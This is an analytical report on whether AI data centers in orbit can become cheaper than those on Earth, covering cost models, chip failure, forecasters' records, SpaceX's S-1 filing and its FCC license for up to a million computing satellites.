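The models mostly agree about present costs but disagree about the 2030s. The research firm SemiAnalysis published its model in *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), and Semafor's *The case for space data centers* (2026) summarizes the figures. Adding $21 billion of chips to both sides of Deutsche Bank's comparison shrinks its cost difference from sixfold to 3.3-fold and places its result for today between those of SemiAnalysis and the consulting firm BCG.

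Deutsche Bank's forecast that orbit will be cheaper by 2032 depends on charging the whole cost of building a ground data center to its first five years, although the building and its power equipment last much longer. Of the bank's $21.5 billion estimate for everything except chips, about $17 billion is construction and $4.5 billion is running costs. If the construction cost were spread over 20 years, as Forethought does, the five-year total would be less than $9 billion. Orbit, at $15 billion in 2032, would then cost 1.7 times as much as the ground instead of being cheaper. Counting interest would narrow this gap but not close it. The analysts also expect a later generation of satellites, launched at $43 per kilogram, to cost $9 billion, about the same as the recalculated ground cost.

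BCG is more pessimistic because it expects many satellites to fail. In its model, 1 MW in orbit costs $660–750 million over 20 years, compared with $230–300 million on Earth. Launches make up about a fifth of the orbital total, so orbit would still be about twice as expensive if launches were free. Chips make up half, which is more than the total cost on Earth. BCG notes that a failure may force an operator to retire a whole satellite. If launches were 67% cheaper and satellites half as heavy, orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as Earth at a failure rate of 30%, and 1.5 times as much at 10%.

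董 reports that Barclays, by contrast, expects orbital data centers to need radiation-hardened chips more than 100 times slower than ordinary ones. Google's beam test and the satellites already running ordinary AI chips suggest this is too pessimistic. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, published the day Musk endorsed the prediction, reports that Google's head of data center energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, has said data centers in space could cost up to 100 times more than on Earth. None of these models gives a figure close to that.

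### Repair and replacement

Brandon Lucia estimates that upkeep in orbit is 10 or even 100 times more costly and complex than on Earth. If operators repaired their satellites, that difference would decide the cost comparison. In van Berkel's table, labor and maintenance for 1 GW on Earth cost $0.2–0.3 billion a year. At ten times that rate, upkeep would add $10–15 billion over five years, about as much as Forethought's total for ground infrastructure and running costs. At a hundred times, it would add $100 billion or more.

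The usual reply to concerns about repair costs is that nobody will repair the hardware. SpaceX already replaces its Starlink satellites when they wear out, and in its preprint Google calls spare chips the simplest solution. The relevant cost is then the value of the hardware that fails, not the price of sending a technician or robot to fix it.

Forethought estimates this cost from a cluster of 16,384 chips that Meta ran on Earth. About 9% of the chips failed per year, and at that rate 38% would have failed after five years. The panels and radiators that served them would be useless, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware except the chips. In its $100 scenario, this comes to about $2.6 billion over five years, or $0.5 billion a year. That is about twice what an operator on Earth pays for labor and maintenance.

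The 38% is a reasonable middle value. An operator would need about 25% more hardware to get the same total computing over five years, and 60% more to keep full capacity until the last day. The failure rate is much less certain. Satellite hardware avoids dust and humidity but is exposed to radiation and the stress of launch, and no one has run enough AI chips in orbit to measure how often they fail.

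Losing a whole satellite is worse. If a solar panel jammed or a thruster failed on a 100-kilowatt satellite, more than $2 million worth of chips would be lost, whereas a broken transformer on Earth leaves the chips unharmed. Turyshev calculates that computing over a five-year mission costs 27% more if 10% of satellites fail each year than if none do, and 58% more if 20% fail each year.

BCG thinks that robots that service satellites could extend the satellites' working lives two to three times, but expects the robots to take more than ten years to become fully operational.

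Chips also lose value while they still work, because newer ones do more with the same power. If chips on the ground improve by 20% a year and 10% of satellites fail each year, Turyshev's 27% penalty grows to 93%. The 93% figure overstates orbit's disadvantage, since chips on Earth age too. But an operator on Earth can put new chips into the same building, while one in orbit has to discard the panels and radiators along with the old chips. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports that Turyshev has since written further papers on launch feasibility, replacement costs and nuclear power in orbit.

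### Delays on Earth

A company that can't get permission to build or a connection to the grid may not care which option is cheaper. Forethought reports that connecting to the grid can take up to five years in many parts of the United States, and that local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion by mid-2025. Nearly half of the 16 GW of planned US capacity has run into obstacles and only 5 GW is under construction, according to 董's account of the Barclays report. Semafor quotes SemiAnalysis as arguing that "space becomes a necessity" if demand soars and a public backlash leads to regulatory bottlenecks.

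Current rents make this a serious argument. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips on the ground. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 1 GW would earn around $50 billion a year. That is more than the cost of building it and running it for five years, which is $42.5 billion by Epoch AI's figures. By Deutsche Bank's figures for 2029, a gigawatt in orbit costs only $4 billion more than one on the ground. At these rents, a company would recover the difference by starting one month earlier.

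But orbit has to compete with the fastest option on Earth, which is to build without waiting for a grid connection. Musk's AI company xAI brought a data center in Memphis online in 122 days and installed gas generators there. In Forethought's model, a data center with its own solar panels and gas turbines costs slightly less than one on the grid. Turbines have long waiting lists too, but a site with solar panels and batteries needs neither turbines nor the grid, and it costs $42.5 billion. Orbit would cost less than that only if launch prices fell below about $185 per kilogram, based on interpolating between Forethought's scenarios.

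Moving computing to orbit would also face delays. Forethought notes that the US aviation regulator has approved up to 145 Starship launches a year from its current sites, enough for only about half a gigawatt of computing. Turyshev calculates that data centers would raise average US electricity demand by 17 to 46 gigawatts between 2023 and 2028. Meeting that increase from orbit would take 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, and no factory yet makes them in volume.

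The timing also weakens the argument. A company that joined a five-year queue today would get its grid connection at the end of 2031, around when orbit becomes competitive in the more optimistic models. Delays on Earth would therefore favor orbit mainly if they lasted well into the 2030s. If they did, companies might put much of their new capacity in orbit even at a higher price.

### Existing data centers

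All these models compare new orbital data centers with new ones on Earth. The owner of an existing 1 GW data center pays only running costs, about $0.9 billion a year, while even Forethought's cheapest orbital scenario costs $6 billion a year.

When the chips in a data center on Earth wear out, the owner can replace them in the same building. For the next five years, computing hardware would cost $25.6 billion by Forethought's figure and running costs would be $4.5 billion by Epoch AI's, for a total of $30.1 billion. Forethought's cheapest orbital scenario, which assumes much lighter hardware and about 25 flights per Starship, costs $30.3 billion. Existing data centers could keep operating on Earth for decades even if orbit became the cheapest place for new ones.

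## Forecasts and the record of the forecasters

The cost models give different results for the 2030s, so the forecasters' past accuracy matters. In November, the only reason Musk gave for believing the prediction was that Page had made many accurate ones before, though Musk did not name any.

### Page's predictions

Page has rarely attached dates to his predictions, but he made an exception for digitizing books. In 2002 the University of Michigan estimated that digitizing the seven million volumes in its library would take 1,000 years, and Page told the university's president that Google could help do it in six. Google announced the project in 2004, and the university passed its millionth digitized volume in early 2008. That pace was too slow to finish in six years, but Page's estimate was far closer than the university's.

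He was also roughly right about energy. In November 2007 he announced that Google would develop renewable electricity cheaper than coal, and said he was optimistic that this would take "years, not decades". Google gave up the program in 2011. By about 2020, a little later than he had hoped, new solar and wind plants were cheaper than new coal plants in most of the world, mainly because other companies, many of them Chinese, had learned to make the equipment cheaply.

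Page's best prediction was about AI. In a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2007, he pointed out that human DNA contains less information than a modern operating system. He inferred that intelligence probably depends more on the amount of computation than on complicated algorithms, and said AI was closer than people thought. He gave no date, but the claim was specific enough to be proven wrong, and AI companies have since made much of their progress by using more computing power.

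Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin's prediction. Waymo now provides millions of trips, as Beals noted when he announced Suncatcher. This is a success for Google, but it is little evidence of Page's own skill at forecasting, because the dated promise was Brin's.

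Page has a worse record in aviation and space. In 2017 he said he would "very soon" be able to take quick personal flights on the Flyer, a small electric aircraft from Kitty Hawk, a company he financed. Kitty Hawk dropped the Flyer in 2020 and closed in 2022. He also invested in Planetary Resources, which planned to mine asteroids and hoped to have a fuel depot in space by 2020. It ran short of money, and a blockchain company bought it in 2018.

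This record is good on where technology is heading but too short to support any particular date. It gives some reason to take Page seriously if he expects a lot of computing to move to space. It gives almost no reason to believe the 99.999% figure, because none of these predictions was about how completely a new technology would replace an old one. Coal plants, for example, are still running even though solar power became cheaper than coal.

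Musk's other recent compliment to Page was about self-replicating probes, a forecast that can't be checked until 2100, the date Fraga gives. Even a probe that left today at the speed of light would be only 74 light-years away by then, in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across, so "exploring the galaxy" can only mean starting to explore it. Musk already liked the idea. In June he described such a probe as part of SpaceX's vision, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). In February he said that Tesla's Optimus robot would become the first self-replicating machine.

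### Musk's predictions

Musk has made many more dated predictions, and some of the boldest came true. When he presented a plan for reusable rockets in 2011, no company had landed and reflown an orbital booster. SpaceX landed one in 2015, flew one again in 2017 and now does so routinely. Starlink had about 10,200 working satellites by the end of June 2026, according to the transcript of an August earnings call that SpaceX (2026) published. His dates are much less reliable:

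| Prediction | Made in | Promised for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of the Falcon Heavy rocket | April 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 |
| First Starlink service | January 2015 | about 2020 | Public trial began in October 2020 |
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | end of 2017 | Tesla never demonstrated it |
| Two cargo ships land on Mars (Musk called the date "aspirational") | September 2017 | 2022 | Not yet |
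| A million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | A small service began in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Starship lands on the Moon without a crew | July 2019 | 2021 | Not yet |
| Starship reaches orbit | September 2019 | March 2020 | September 2026 |

Starlink, a very large project, took only about 15% longer than Musk said it would. Falcon Heavy took more than three times as long as he said, and Starship took 14 times as long, although SpaceX deliberately kept several earlier Starship test flights just short of orbit. In February 2026, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. With a delay proportional to Starlink's, that would come true in mid-2029, with Falcon Heavy's in 2036, and with Starship's in 2068. These are famous cases rather than a fair sample, so averaging them would be pointless, but they give an idea of the range.

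Musk's target date for Mars keeps slipping. Zimmerman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*, reports that Musk now puts the Moon first. Musk expects to establish a city there within ten years and to start sending material to Mars within seven.

Musk's forecasts are better when the hardware already exists. In early August, he expected SpaceX to try to catch a returning Starship and its booster at the end of that month (Fortune, 2026). The launch tower caught the ship in mid-November, two and a half months after that target (Kennedy, 2026, *Is Starmind Realistic?*). He had also said on the earnings call that SpaceX would try to catch both stages this year, but it has not yet caught the booster for this version of the rocket.

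Musk's most relevant earlier prediction came in 2011, when he said that rockets as reusable as airplanes could cut the cost of reaching space by as much as a factor of 100. At the time, SpaceX listed a Falcon 9 launch at $50 million to $60 million. It now charges $74 million, but the rocket carries about twice as much, so the price per kilogram has fallen by less than half before adjusting for inflation. This doesn't refute his prediction, because SpaceX reuses only part of the Falcon 9. On the August call, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, gave a more modest target for Starship, a tenfold cut in launch costs from the Falcon 9. A tenfold cut in today's Falcon 9 price would bring it to about $340 per kilogram, well above the $200 in Google's preprint.

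At the end of his February interview, Musk said it is better for one's quality of life to be optimistic and wrong than pessimistic and right. Earlier, when asked about governments and robots, he said that he could name the endpoint many years ahead but that the path there is hard to predict. His record fits that description, which is a reason to give much less weight to when he says something will happen than to the general direction he predicts.

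### Musk's 36 months

Between November 2025 and February 2026, Musk's latest date for orbital computing moved from November 2030 to February 2029. At an investment forum in November, he said that satellites would be the cheapest way to do AI computing within five years. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he said two years, or three at the latest. On February 2, when SpaceX announced its merger with his AI company, xAI, he wrote that it would take "2 to 3 years", as Fortune (2026) reported. Three days later he said 36 months or less, and probably closer to 30. Starship, on which the forecast depends, didn't fly during this period, while SpaceX merged with xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

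Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, conducted the interview *Elon Musk*, which gives the fullest account of Musk's reasons. Patel first objected that energy makes up only 10% to 15% of the cost of a data center, while chips make up most of it and nobody can repair them in space. Musk answered that the problem is getting electricity at all. He said chip production is growing exponentially while electricity output outside China is almost flat, and manufacturers have sold out of gas turbines through 2030. He thought repairs wouldn't matter much, because operators can run new chips on the ground first to weed out early failures.

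Musk predicts that computing in orbit will be cheaper, but most of his argument is that the ground will run out of power, which could favor orbit even at a higher price. His argument about cost is that a solar panel yields about five times as much energy in space and needs no batteries, which he thinks makes solar power there ten times cheaper. That saving would apply only to energy, which is a small part of the total cost.

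The timing in Musk's argument is also a problem. He told Patel and Collison that the limiting factor is electricity over one year and chips over three to four years. He expects orbit to become the better option in three years, when chips would be the constraint, and satellites need as many chips as data centers on the ground do. He also said flatly that companies "won't be able to scale on the ground". SpaceX has since scaled there, from 0.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in mid-2025 to 1.4 in mid-2026, and Musk said in August that it could have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027.

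Musk's broader claim, that space is "the only way to scale", makes more sense for amounts of power far beyond today's, such as a real share of the Sun's output. Patel argued that solar panels on 1% of US land could supply a terawatt, about twice average US electricity use, and Musk answered with his point about permits. Musk also understated how much power the Sun could provide. He said a millionth of its output would be about 100,000 times the world's electricity supply, but it would be about 100 million times.

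### How much he expects, and when

When Collison asked how much AI capacity there would be in space in five years, Musk predicted that SpaceX would be launching more every year than the total on Earth, at "a few hundred gigawatts per year". Patel estimated that 100 gigawatts would take about 10,000 Starship launches, and Musk agreed. At that rate, 300 gigawatts a year would take 30,000 launches, or one about every 18 minutes. With Turyshev's heavier satellites and 150 tons per flight, it would take 80,000 launches a year. SpaceX launched 78 rockets in the first half of 2026.

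In August, Musk gave a more specific schedule, with the first computing satellite flying in the fourth quarter of 2027 and "significant scale" in 2028, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*. SpaceX had given investors a later start, "as early as 2028". The satellite would carry a version of an Nvidia rack that draws 175 kilowatts on average. At that power, SpaceX would need about 5,700 satellites to match one 1-gigawatt data center. It would need at least 43,000 to match the capacity Musk expects it to have on the ground at the end of 2027. That is more than four times the number of Starlink satellites it had working in mid-2026, seven years after it launched the first batch. Ehsan also reports that SpaceX's planned spaceport in Louisiana won't launch anything before 2029.

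Musk nevertheless brought the forecast forward again. In February he expected computing in orbit to overtake computing on the ground around early 2031. In October, when SpaceX had not flown any Starmind satellites, he moved the date to 2029, at least for new capacity.

Musk's plans for Starship would not produce a 99.999% share even if he met every date. If SpaceX launched as much computing each year as there was on Earth, and neither amount grew, 50% of computing would be in orbit after one year and 99% after 99 years. Reaching 99.999% would take about 100,000 years. Musk expects fuel supplies to limit launches from Earth to around a terawatt of computing a year. To go beyond that, he wants to build satellites on the Moon and launch them with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that needs no rocket. He thinks this could deliver a petawatt (1,000 terawatts) a year. At that rate, if computing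 on Earth stayed at 100 gigawatts, orbit could reach the 10,000 terawatts needed for a 99.999% share in ten years. This is the only route Musk described in the interview that is large enough to reach the share he endorsed, and he gave no date for it.

### What other people in the industry expect

Travis Beals, the head of Suncatcher, disagrees with Musk about the date. In October 2026 he told NPR that he doesn't see orbit becoming cheaper "in the next five years" and thinks it will take longer. That would put it after late 2031, more than two and a half years after Musk's deadline. Beals has an incentive to make his own project sound urgent, which makes his caution more believable. He does share the general idea, and wrote when he announced the project that space "may be the best place to scale AI compute", as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s Project Suncatcher*.

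His boss, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, was more confident in a Fox News interview in November 2025. Pichai expected space to be a normal place for data centers in about ten years, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says we’re just a decade away*. Quartz quotes him as having "no doubt" about this and expecting it in "a decade or so". But space could become a normal place for data centers and still host only a small share of computing, just as offshore wind farms are a normal way to generate electricity but supply only a small part of it.

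Jeff Bezos owns the rocket company Blue Origin and would profit from the same boom as Musk. In October 2025 he said that companies would build gigawatt data centers in space in more than 10 years but probably less than 20, and that these would cost less than data centers on Earth within a couple of decades. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in February 2026 that the idea was ridiculous in present conditions and wouldn't matter at scale this decade, citing launch costs and the difficulty of fixing a broken chip in orbit. Altman is a rival of Musk's and has committed OpenAI to enormous data centers on the ground, so he too has a stake in the outcome. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told investors the same month that the economics were poor but would improve. Nvidia sells chips to both sides and has since worked with SpaceX on the rack for its satellites.

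The forecast closest to Page's comes from Philip Johnston, whose company Starcloud sells computing in orbit. He told Sequoia Capital that space will become the main location for AI computing within a decade. In October 2025, he predicted on Nvidia's blog that nearly all new data centers would be in space in ten years.

| Claim | Forecaster and date | By when |
|---|---|---|
| In use at significant scale | Musk, August 2026 | 2028 |
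| | Altman, February 2026 | not this decade |
| | Pichai, November 2025 ("normal") | about 2035 |
| | Bezos, October 2025 (gigawatt data centers) | 2035–2045 |
| Cheaper than Earth | Musk, February 2026 | February 2029 at the latest |
| | Beals, October 2026 | after October 2031 |
| | Bezos, October 2025 | about 2045 |
| | Huang, February 2026 ("poor" today) | no date |
| Most computing | Musk, February 2026 | soon after early 2031 |
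| | Johnston, 2025 (AI only) | about 2035 |
| | Beals, October 2026 ("perhaps") | "the really-long run" |
| Nearly all computing | Johnston, October 2025 (new data centers only) | about 2035 |
| | Musk, September 2026 (rounds to 100%) | no date |
| | Page, as retold in November 2026 (99.999%) | no date |

Engineers without a product to sell are generally more doubtful, but they have mostly answered narrower questions. Van Berkel thinks even ten years is optimistic for training the largest models in orbit at a competitive cost. Brandon Lucia told NPR that, because upkeep is so much harder in space, "there has to be a big payoff". Neither gives a date by which computing as a whole might move to space.

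### What their agreement is worth

Nearly everyone in the table thinks that large data centers in orbit will make sense eventually. Their agreement is some evidence for the idea, because they see costs and designs that outsiders don't, and Google and SpaceX have put hardware and money behind it. If the physics made it unworkable, some of their engineers would probably have found out by now.

But the forecasters have business ties to one another. Google owns part of SpaceX and buys launches and computing from it, Nvidia supplies SpaceX, and Starcloud flew an Nvidia chip running a Google model. More importantly, nearly all of them assume that a fully reusable rocket will make launches very cheap, so their forecasts together are worth little more than one forecast. If Starship launches end up costing $500 per kilogram, most of the optimistic forecasts will be wrong.

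Musk, Beals and Bezos all want orbital computing to succeed, but they disagree about when it will become cheaper than computing on Earth, with dates ranging from 2029 to about 2045. Someone who only wanted to promote the idea is unlikely to have chosen 2045. The share of computing they agree will move is also well below Page's figure. Apart from Musk, only Johnston expects nearly all of any category of computing to move to space, and he was talking only about new construction.

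SpaceX and Google have so far put almost all of their computing investment into capacity on Earth, but this doesn't show that either company privately doubts the forecasts. SpaceX invested about $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, of which $15.8 billion went to AI computing infrastructure. The rest had to cover Starship, launch sites and all its satellites. Pichai expects Google to invest $180 billion to $190 billion this year, and one refrigerator-sized satellite would account for a tiny fraction of that. Johnsen said that new computing capacity now pays for itself in less than a year, so a data center that SpaceX opens on Earth in 2027 could earn back its cost before February 2029, even if Musk turned out to be right.

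## What SpaceX told investors and what US regulators approved

SpaceX's S-1, the registration document that a company files with US securities regulators before it sells shares to the public, is a better guide than Musk's interviews to what SpaceX thought it could defend. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document misstates an important fact or leaves out one that they needed to avoid being misled, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Musk risks little when a forecast he made on a podcast turns out to be wrong.

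### The plan in the S-1

SpaceX expects to begin deploying computing satellites "as early as 2028", according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1. The company describes constellations of "potentially millions of satellites" in sun-synchronous orbits, and Starlink would connect these satellites to users on the ground. As an example of their work, it gives inference, or running finished AI models, which suits satellites better than training does.

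SpaceX worded its claims carefully, writing that it "believes" the satellites will handle such work at greater scale and efficiency than computers on Earth, and that it "expects" to start "as early as 2028". The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an opinion in a registration document isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong. Investors have to show that the company didn't hold the opinion, or that it hid facts that undermined it. "As early as 2028" also sets no latest date, so a first launch in 2032 wouldn't make the sentence false.

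SpaceX made at least one claim without any such qualification. It listed being "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale" among its achievements, although it hadn't yet flown a computing satellite.

The document lists 41 outside reports as sources for its market data and forecasts. Only one has a title about data centers in space, and its author is Philip Johnston of Starcloud, a company that is developing them.

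SpaceX's short-term forecasts in the S-1 have been more accurate than most of Musk's. The company expected Starship to start carrying satellites to orbit in the second half of 2026, and it did so in September, though with 26 Starlink V3 satellites per flight instead of the eventual maximum of 60. SpaceX also wants to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less, slightly below the $200 in Google's preprint.

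### What the risk factors are worth

An S-1 must also contain a section on risk factors. SpaceX warned investors that its plans for computing in orbit are technically complex and unproven, that the hardware will face a harsh environment, and that the business may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report summarized in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026). The company also warned that it can't repair the satellites in orbit and that its plans need more chips than it can obtain.

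Satellite Today calls the contradiction between these warnings and the public pitch "the real story", but lawyers write risk factors to protect the company. If SpaceX warns that a business may fail and it does, investors will find it hard to argue that they weren't told. Leaving out a risk can be expensive and including one costs almost nothing, so companies list nearly every risk they can think of. A drug company will warn that regulators may reject its new medicine whether the medicine is excellent or useless. Almost any company would also warn, as SpaceX does, that its estimates of future markets may be inaccurate.

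The warning that orbital computing may not be viable is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX expects it to fail. The warnings about repairs and chips deserve more weight because they describe specific features of the plan, and outsiders have identified the same problems. The risk factors are also some evidence that SpaceX had not found a fatal flaw in its design by June. Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem only as a possibility when it has already happened, so if SpaceX had known of such a flaw, warning that the plan "may" fail would have exposed it to lawsuits.

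| Subject | Musk in public | SpaceX to investors |
|---|---|---|
| First computing satellite | Fourth quarter of 2027 (said in August 2026) | "As early as 2028" |
| Cost | Cheapest place for AI by February 2029 (said in February 2026) | May never be commercially viable |
| Scale | In five years, more launched each year than the total on Earth (said in February 2026) | "Potentially millions of satellites" |

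The start date is the main change since the S-1. Two months after the shares began trading, Musk brought it forward. SpaceX may have made progress on the design, but making forecasts also carries less legal risk now. A 1995 law protects companies from many lawsuits over forecasts if they add suitable warnings, but it doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering.

### Terafab and the supply of chips

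SpaceX is working with Tesla and Intel on Terafab, a manufacturing project meant to address the shortage of chips. Its long-term goal is to produce enough computing hardware each year to draw one terawatt of power, more than 30 times as much as all the AI chips sold through 2025 combined.

Terafab is at a very early stage. SpaceX told investors that it had agreed only on a general framework with Tesla, and that the companies still had to negotiate each specific project, including its timetable, milestones and cost. TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, took about four and a half years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory in May 2020 to mass production there in late 2024. If Terafab took as long from mid-2026, it would start producing around the end of 2030, almost two years after Musk's deadline for orbit to become the cheapest place for AI.

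SpaceX names chip manufacturing, data center infrastructure and power generation as the key constraints on the growth of AI. Moving computing to orbit can't relieve the shortage of chips, but Terafab would address it. More chips would make orbit's advantage in power more valuable, though SpaceX could also install them on the ground.

Terafab's goal of a terawatt of chips a year also limits orbit's share of computing. If every chip went to space and lasted five years, orbit would eventually have 5 terawatts running, or 98% of the total if computing on Earth stayed at 100 gigawatts. A 99.999% share would require 10,000 terawatts in orbit, and maintaining that would take the output of 2,000 Terafabs.

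### The application and the objections to it

SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for its license on January 30, 2026, three days before it announced its merger with xAI. The FCC regulates the use of radio frequencies in the US, which satellites need to communicate with the ground. On February 4, it invited comments on the application.

The application described the system as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization", according to Advanced Television's *FCC welcomes Musk's 1m satellite plan* (2026). The term comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev and means a civilization that uses the entire energy output of its star. At 175 kilowatts each, a million of SpaceX's planned satellites would use 175 gigawatts, and the Sun puts out about two million billion times as much.

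Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society filed petitions to deny, formally asking the commission to reject the application. Amazon called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Amazon is building a satellite internet service that competes with Starlink, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, has his own plans for computing in orbit, so it had good reasons to want SpaceX delayed. The astronomers have no competing product and object because of the effect on the night sky. SpaceX answered the objections on March 16 in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

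The arithmetic supports Amazon's criticism. If satellites last five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day, to keep a million working. According to the S-1, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 metric tons in total by March 2026. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a 175-kilowatt satellite would weigh 7 tons, and a million of them would weigh about 950 times that total. Even at Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, they would weigh about 240 times that total.

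### What the license allows

The commission approved part of the application on November 25 and deferred another part. It called the decision the first US authorization of its kind, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists four deadlines. The table's last column shows how many satellites SpaceX would have to launch each day if it waited as long as the license permits and no satellites needed replacing.

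| Deadline | Satellites | Computing power at 175 kW each | Launched per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 175 kW | |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 17.5 GW | 137 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 87.5 GW | 365 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 175 GW | 684 |

Starship's current version is designed to carry 100 tons, or fourteen 7-ton satellites. To launch 684 a day, SpaceX would need about 49 flights a day, or 12 if the satellites were as light as Musk hopes. At the approved maximum of 145 flights a year, SpaceX would take 49 years to launch the first 100,000 satellites, or 12 years with the lighter design.

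These deadlines are lenient at first. The commission's standard rule gives operators six years to launch half of a constellation and nine to finish it, which would have meant November 2032 and November 2035. SpaceX had asked for an exemption. Its schedule has the same intervals that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, has applied to large constellations since 2019. Under the union's rules, an operator has seven years to put its first satellite to use. Counting from the end of those seven years, it has two years to reach 10% of the constellation, five to reach 50% and seven to finish.

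The license therefore does not support Musk's forecast that far more computing will be deployed in orbit than on the ground in 2029. SpaceX could comply with the license for the next seven years by launching only one satellite. If companies added 100 gigawatts on the ground in 2029, SpaceX would need about 570,000 satellites to match it, more than the license requires before November 2038.

Reports disagree on whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that the authorization doesn't specify this, whereas Smith gives a deadline for the last of them. Both may be right in practice, because under the commission's general rules an operator that misses a deadline usually keeps the satellites it has in orbit and loses the right to launch the rest. The commission can also extend deadlines, and in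 January 2026 Amazon asked it for two more years to launch half of its constellation of about 3,200 satellites.

SpaceX asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up. It received approval for six altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* and Smith. A million satellites would fit easily, since their solar panels would cover only a few hundred square kilometers. But if computing on Earth used 100 gigawatts, there would not be enough room to put 99.999% of all computing in these orbits. Seen from the Sun, dawn-dusk orbits at the approved altitudes form a ring of about 22 million square kilometers, which is smaller than the area of panels required, even with no gaps between them.

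The commission hasn't yet approved SpaceX's debris plan for satellites above 600 kilometers, where thin air takes much longer to bring down a dead satellite. It also deferred a request to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the first satellites will fly just below some Canadian ones. SpaceX must tell the commission twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from operation.

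The radio conditions are stricter than the deadlines. SpaceX may transmit to the ground at 18.8–19.3 gigahertz and from the ground at 28.6–29.1 gigahertz, but only for backup and emergency control. It can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference. Prompts and answers will therefore have to travel by laser, most likely to and from Starlink satellites, which have their own frequencies for reaching users. This makes Starmind dependent on Starlink, but it also means the commission gave away very little radio spectrum.

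The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in late 2027, as Musk plans, the license will expire in late 2042, only two years after the deadline for the full constellation. SpaceX would then need a renewal to keep operating the satellites.

### What a license establishes

Smith explains that the commission sets deadlines to stop companies from reserving frequencies that others could use. It does not assess whether a satellite will make money or compute more cheaply than a data center on the ground, so its approval is not evidence that the plan will work commercially. Approval does remove a legal obstacle, which matters to investors. SpaceX still needs launch licenses from the aviation regulator, and it needs approval of its debris plan to operate above 600 kilometers.

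Starlink shows that a constellation can be much smaller than the one its operator proposed. SpaceX sought permission for 42,000 Starlink satellites and has a little over 11,000 in orbit, according to Newsweek, or about 26%. Regulators account for part of the difference. In January 2026 the FCC raised the number of second-generation Starlinks that SpaceX may launch from 7,500 to 15,000 and deferred its request for more. Starlink has still succeeded with far fewer than 42,000 satellites. In March, with about 9,600 in orbit, it had 10.3 million subscribers, and SpaceX's satellite internet business had earned an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025.

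If SpaceX launched the same fraction of Starmind, it would have about 260,000 computing satellites drawing 46 gigawatts. If data centers on Earth used 100 gigawatts, those satellites would account for less than a third of all computing.

The full million satellites would account for 64% of all computing if Earth had the same 100 gigawatts. If computing on Earth grew to 1,000 gigawatts by 2040, their share would be 15%. SpaceX would need further licenses for the "potentially millions" of satellites in its S-1, and many more for Terafab, whose yearly output would be enough for 5.7 million 175-kilowatt satellites.

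Money may limit SpaceX more than regulatory approval does. In Forethought's cheapest scenario, a gigawatt in orbit costs $30.3 billion over five years, including chips. At that price, 175 gigawatts would cost about $5.3 trillion, more than 280 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. SpaceX could spread the cost over many years and, if earlier satellites were profitable, use their income to pay for later ones.

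### Rival constellations

Projects for computing in orbit have multiplied since last year, according to *US Clears SpaceX to Launch One Million Orbital Data Centre Satellites* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies that plan satellite constellations for computing. Five are American and need the commission's approval, Smith reports, but only SpaceX has received it so far.

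Bezos's Blue Origin has applied for up to 51,600 satellites under the name Project Sunrise, and Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000. Together, that is 14% of Starmind's total. A startup called Orbital also wants to build a constellation. China plans an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to state media reports cited by Newsweek.

The number of applicants is evidence that companies take the idea seriously, but it is little help in predicting how much computing will move. Applying costs little compared with building a constellation, and a company that waits may lose the best orbits to rivals. Brendan Carr, the commission's chairman, has presented the approval as part of a race for "super intelligence", so the commission will probably be receptive to American applicants. That reduces the regulatory risk for data centers in orbit while legislators are proposing limits on those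 on the ground.

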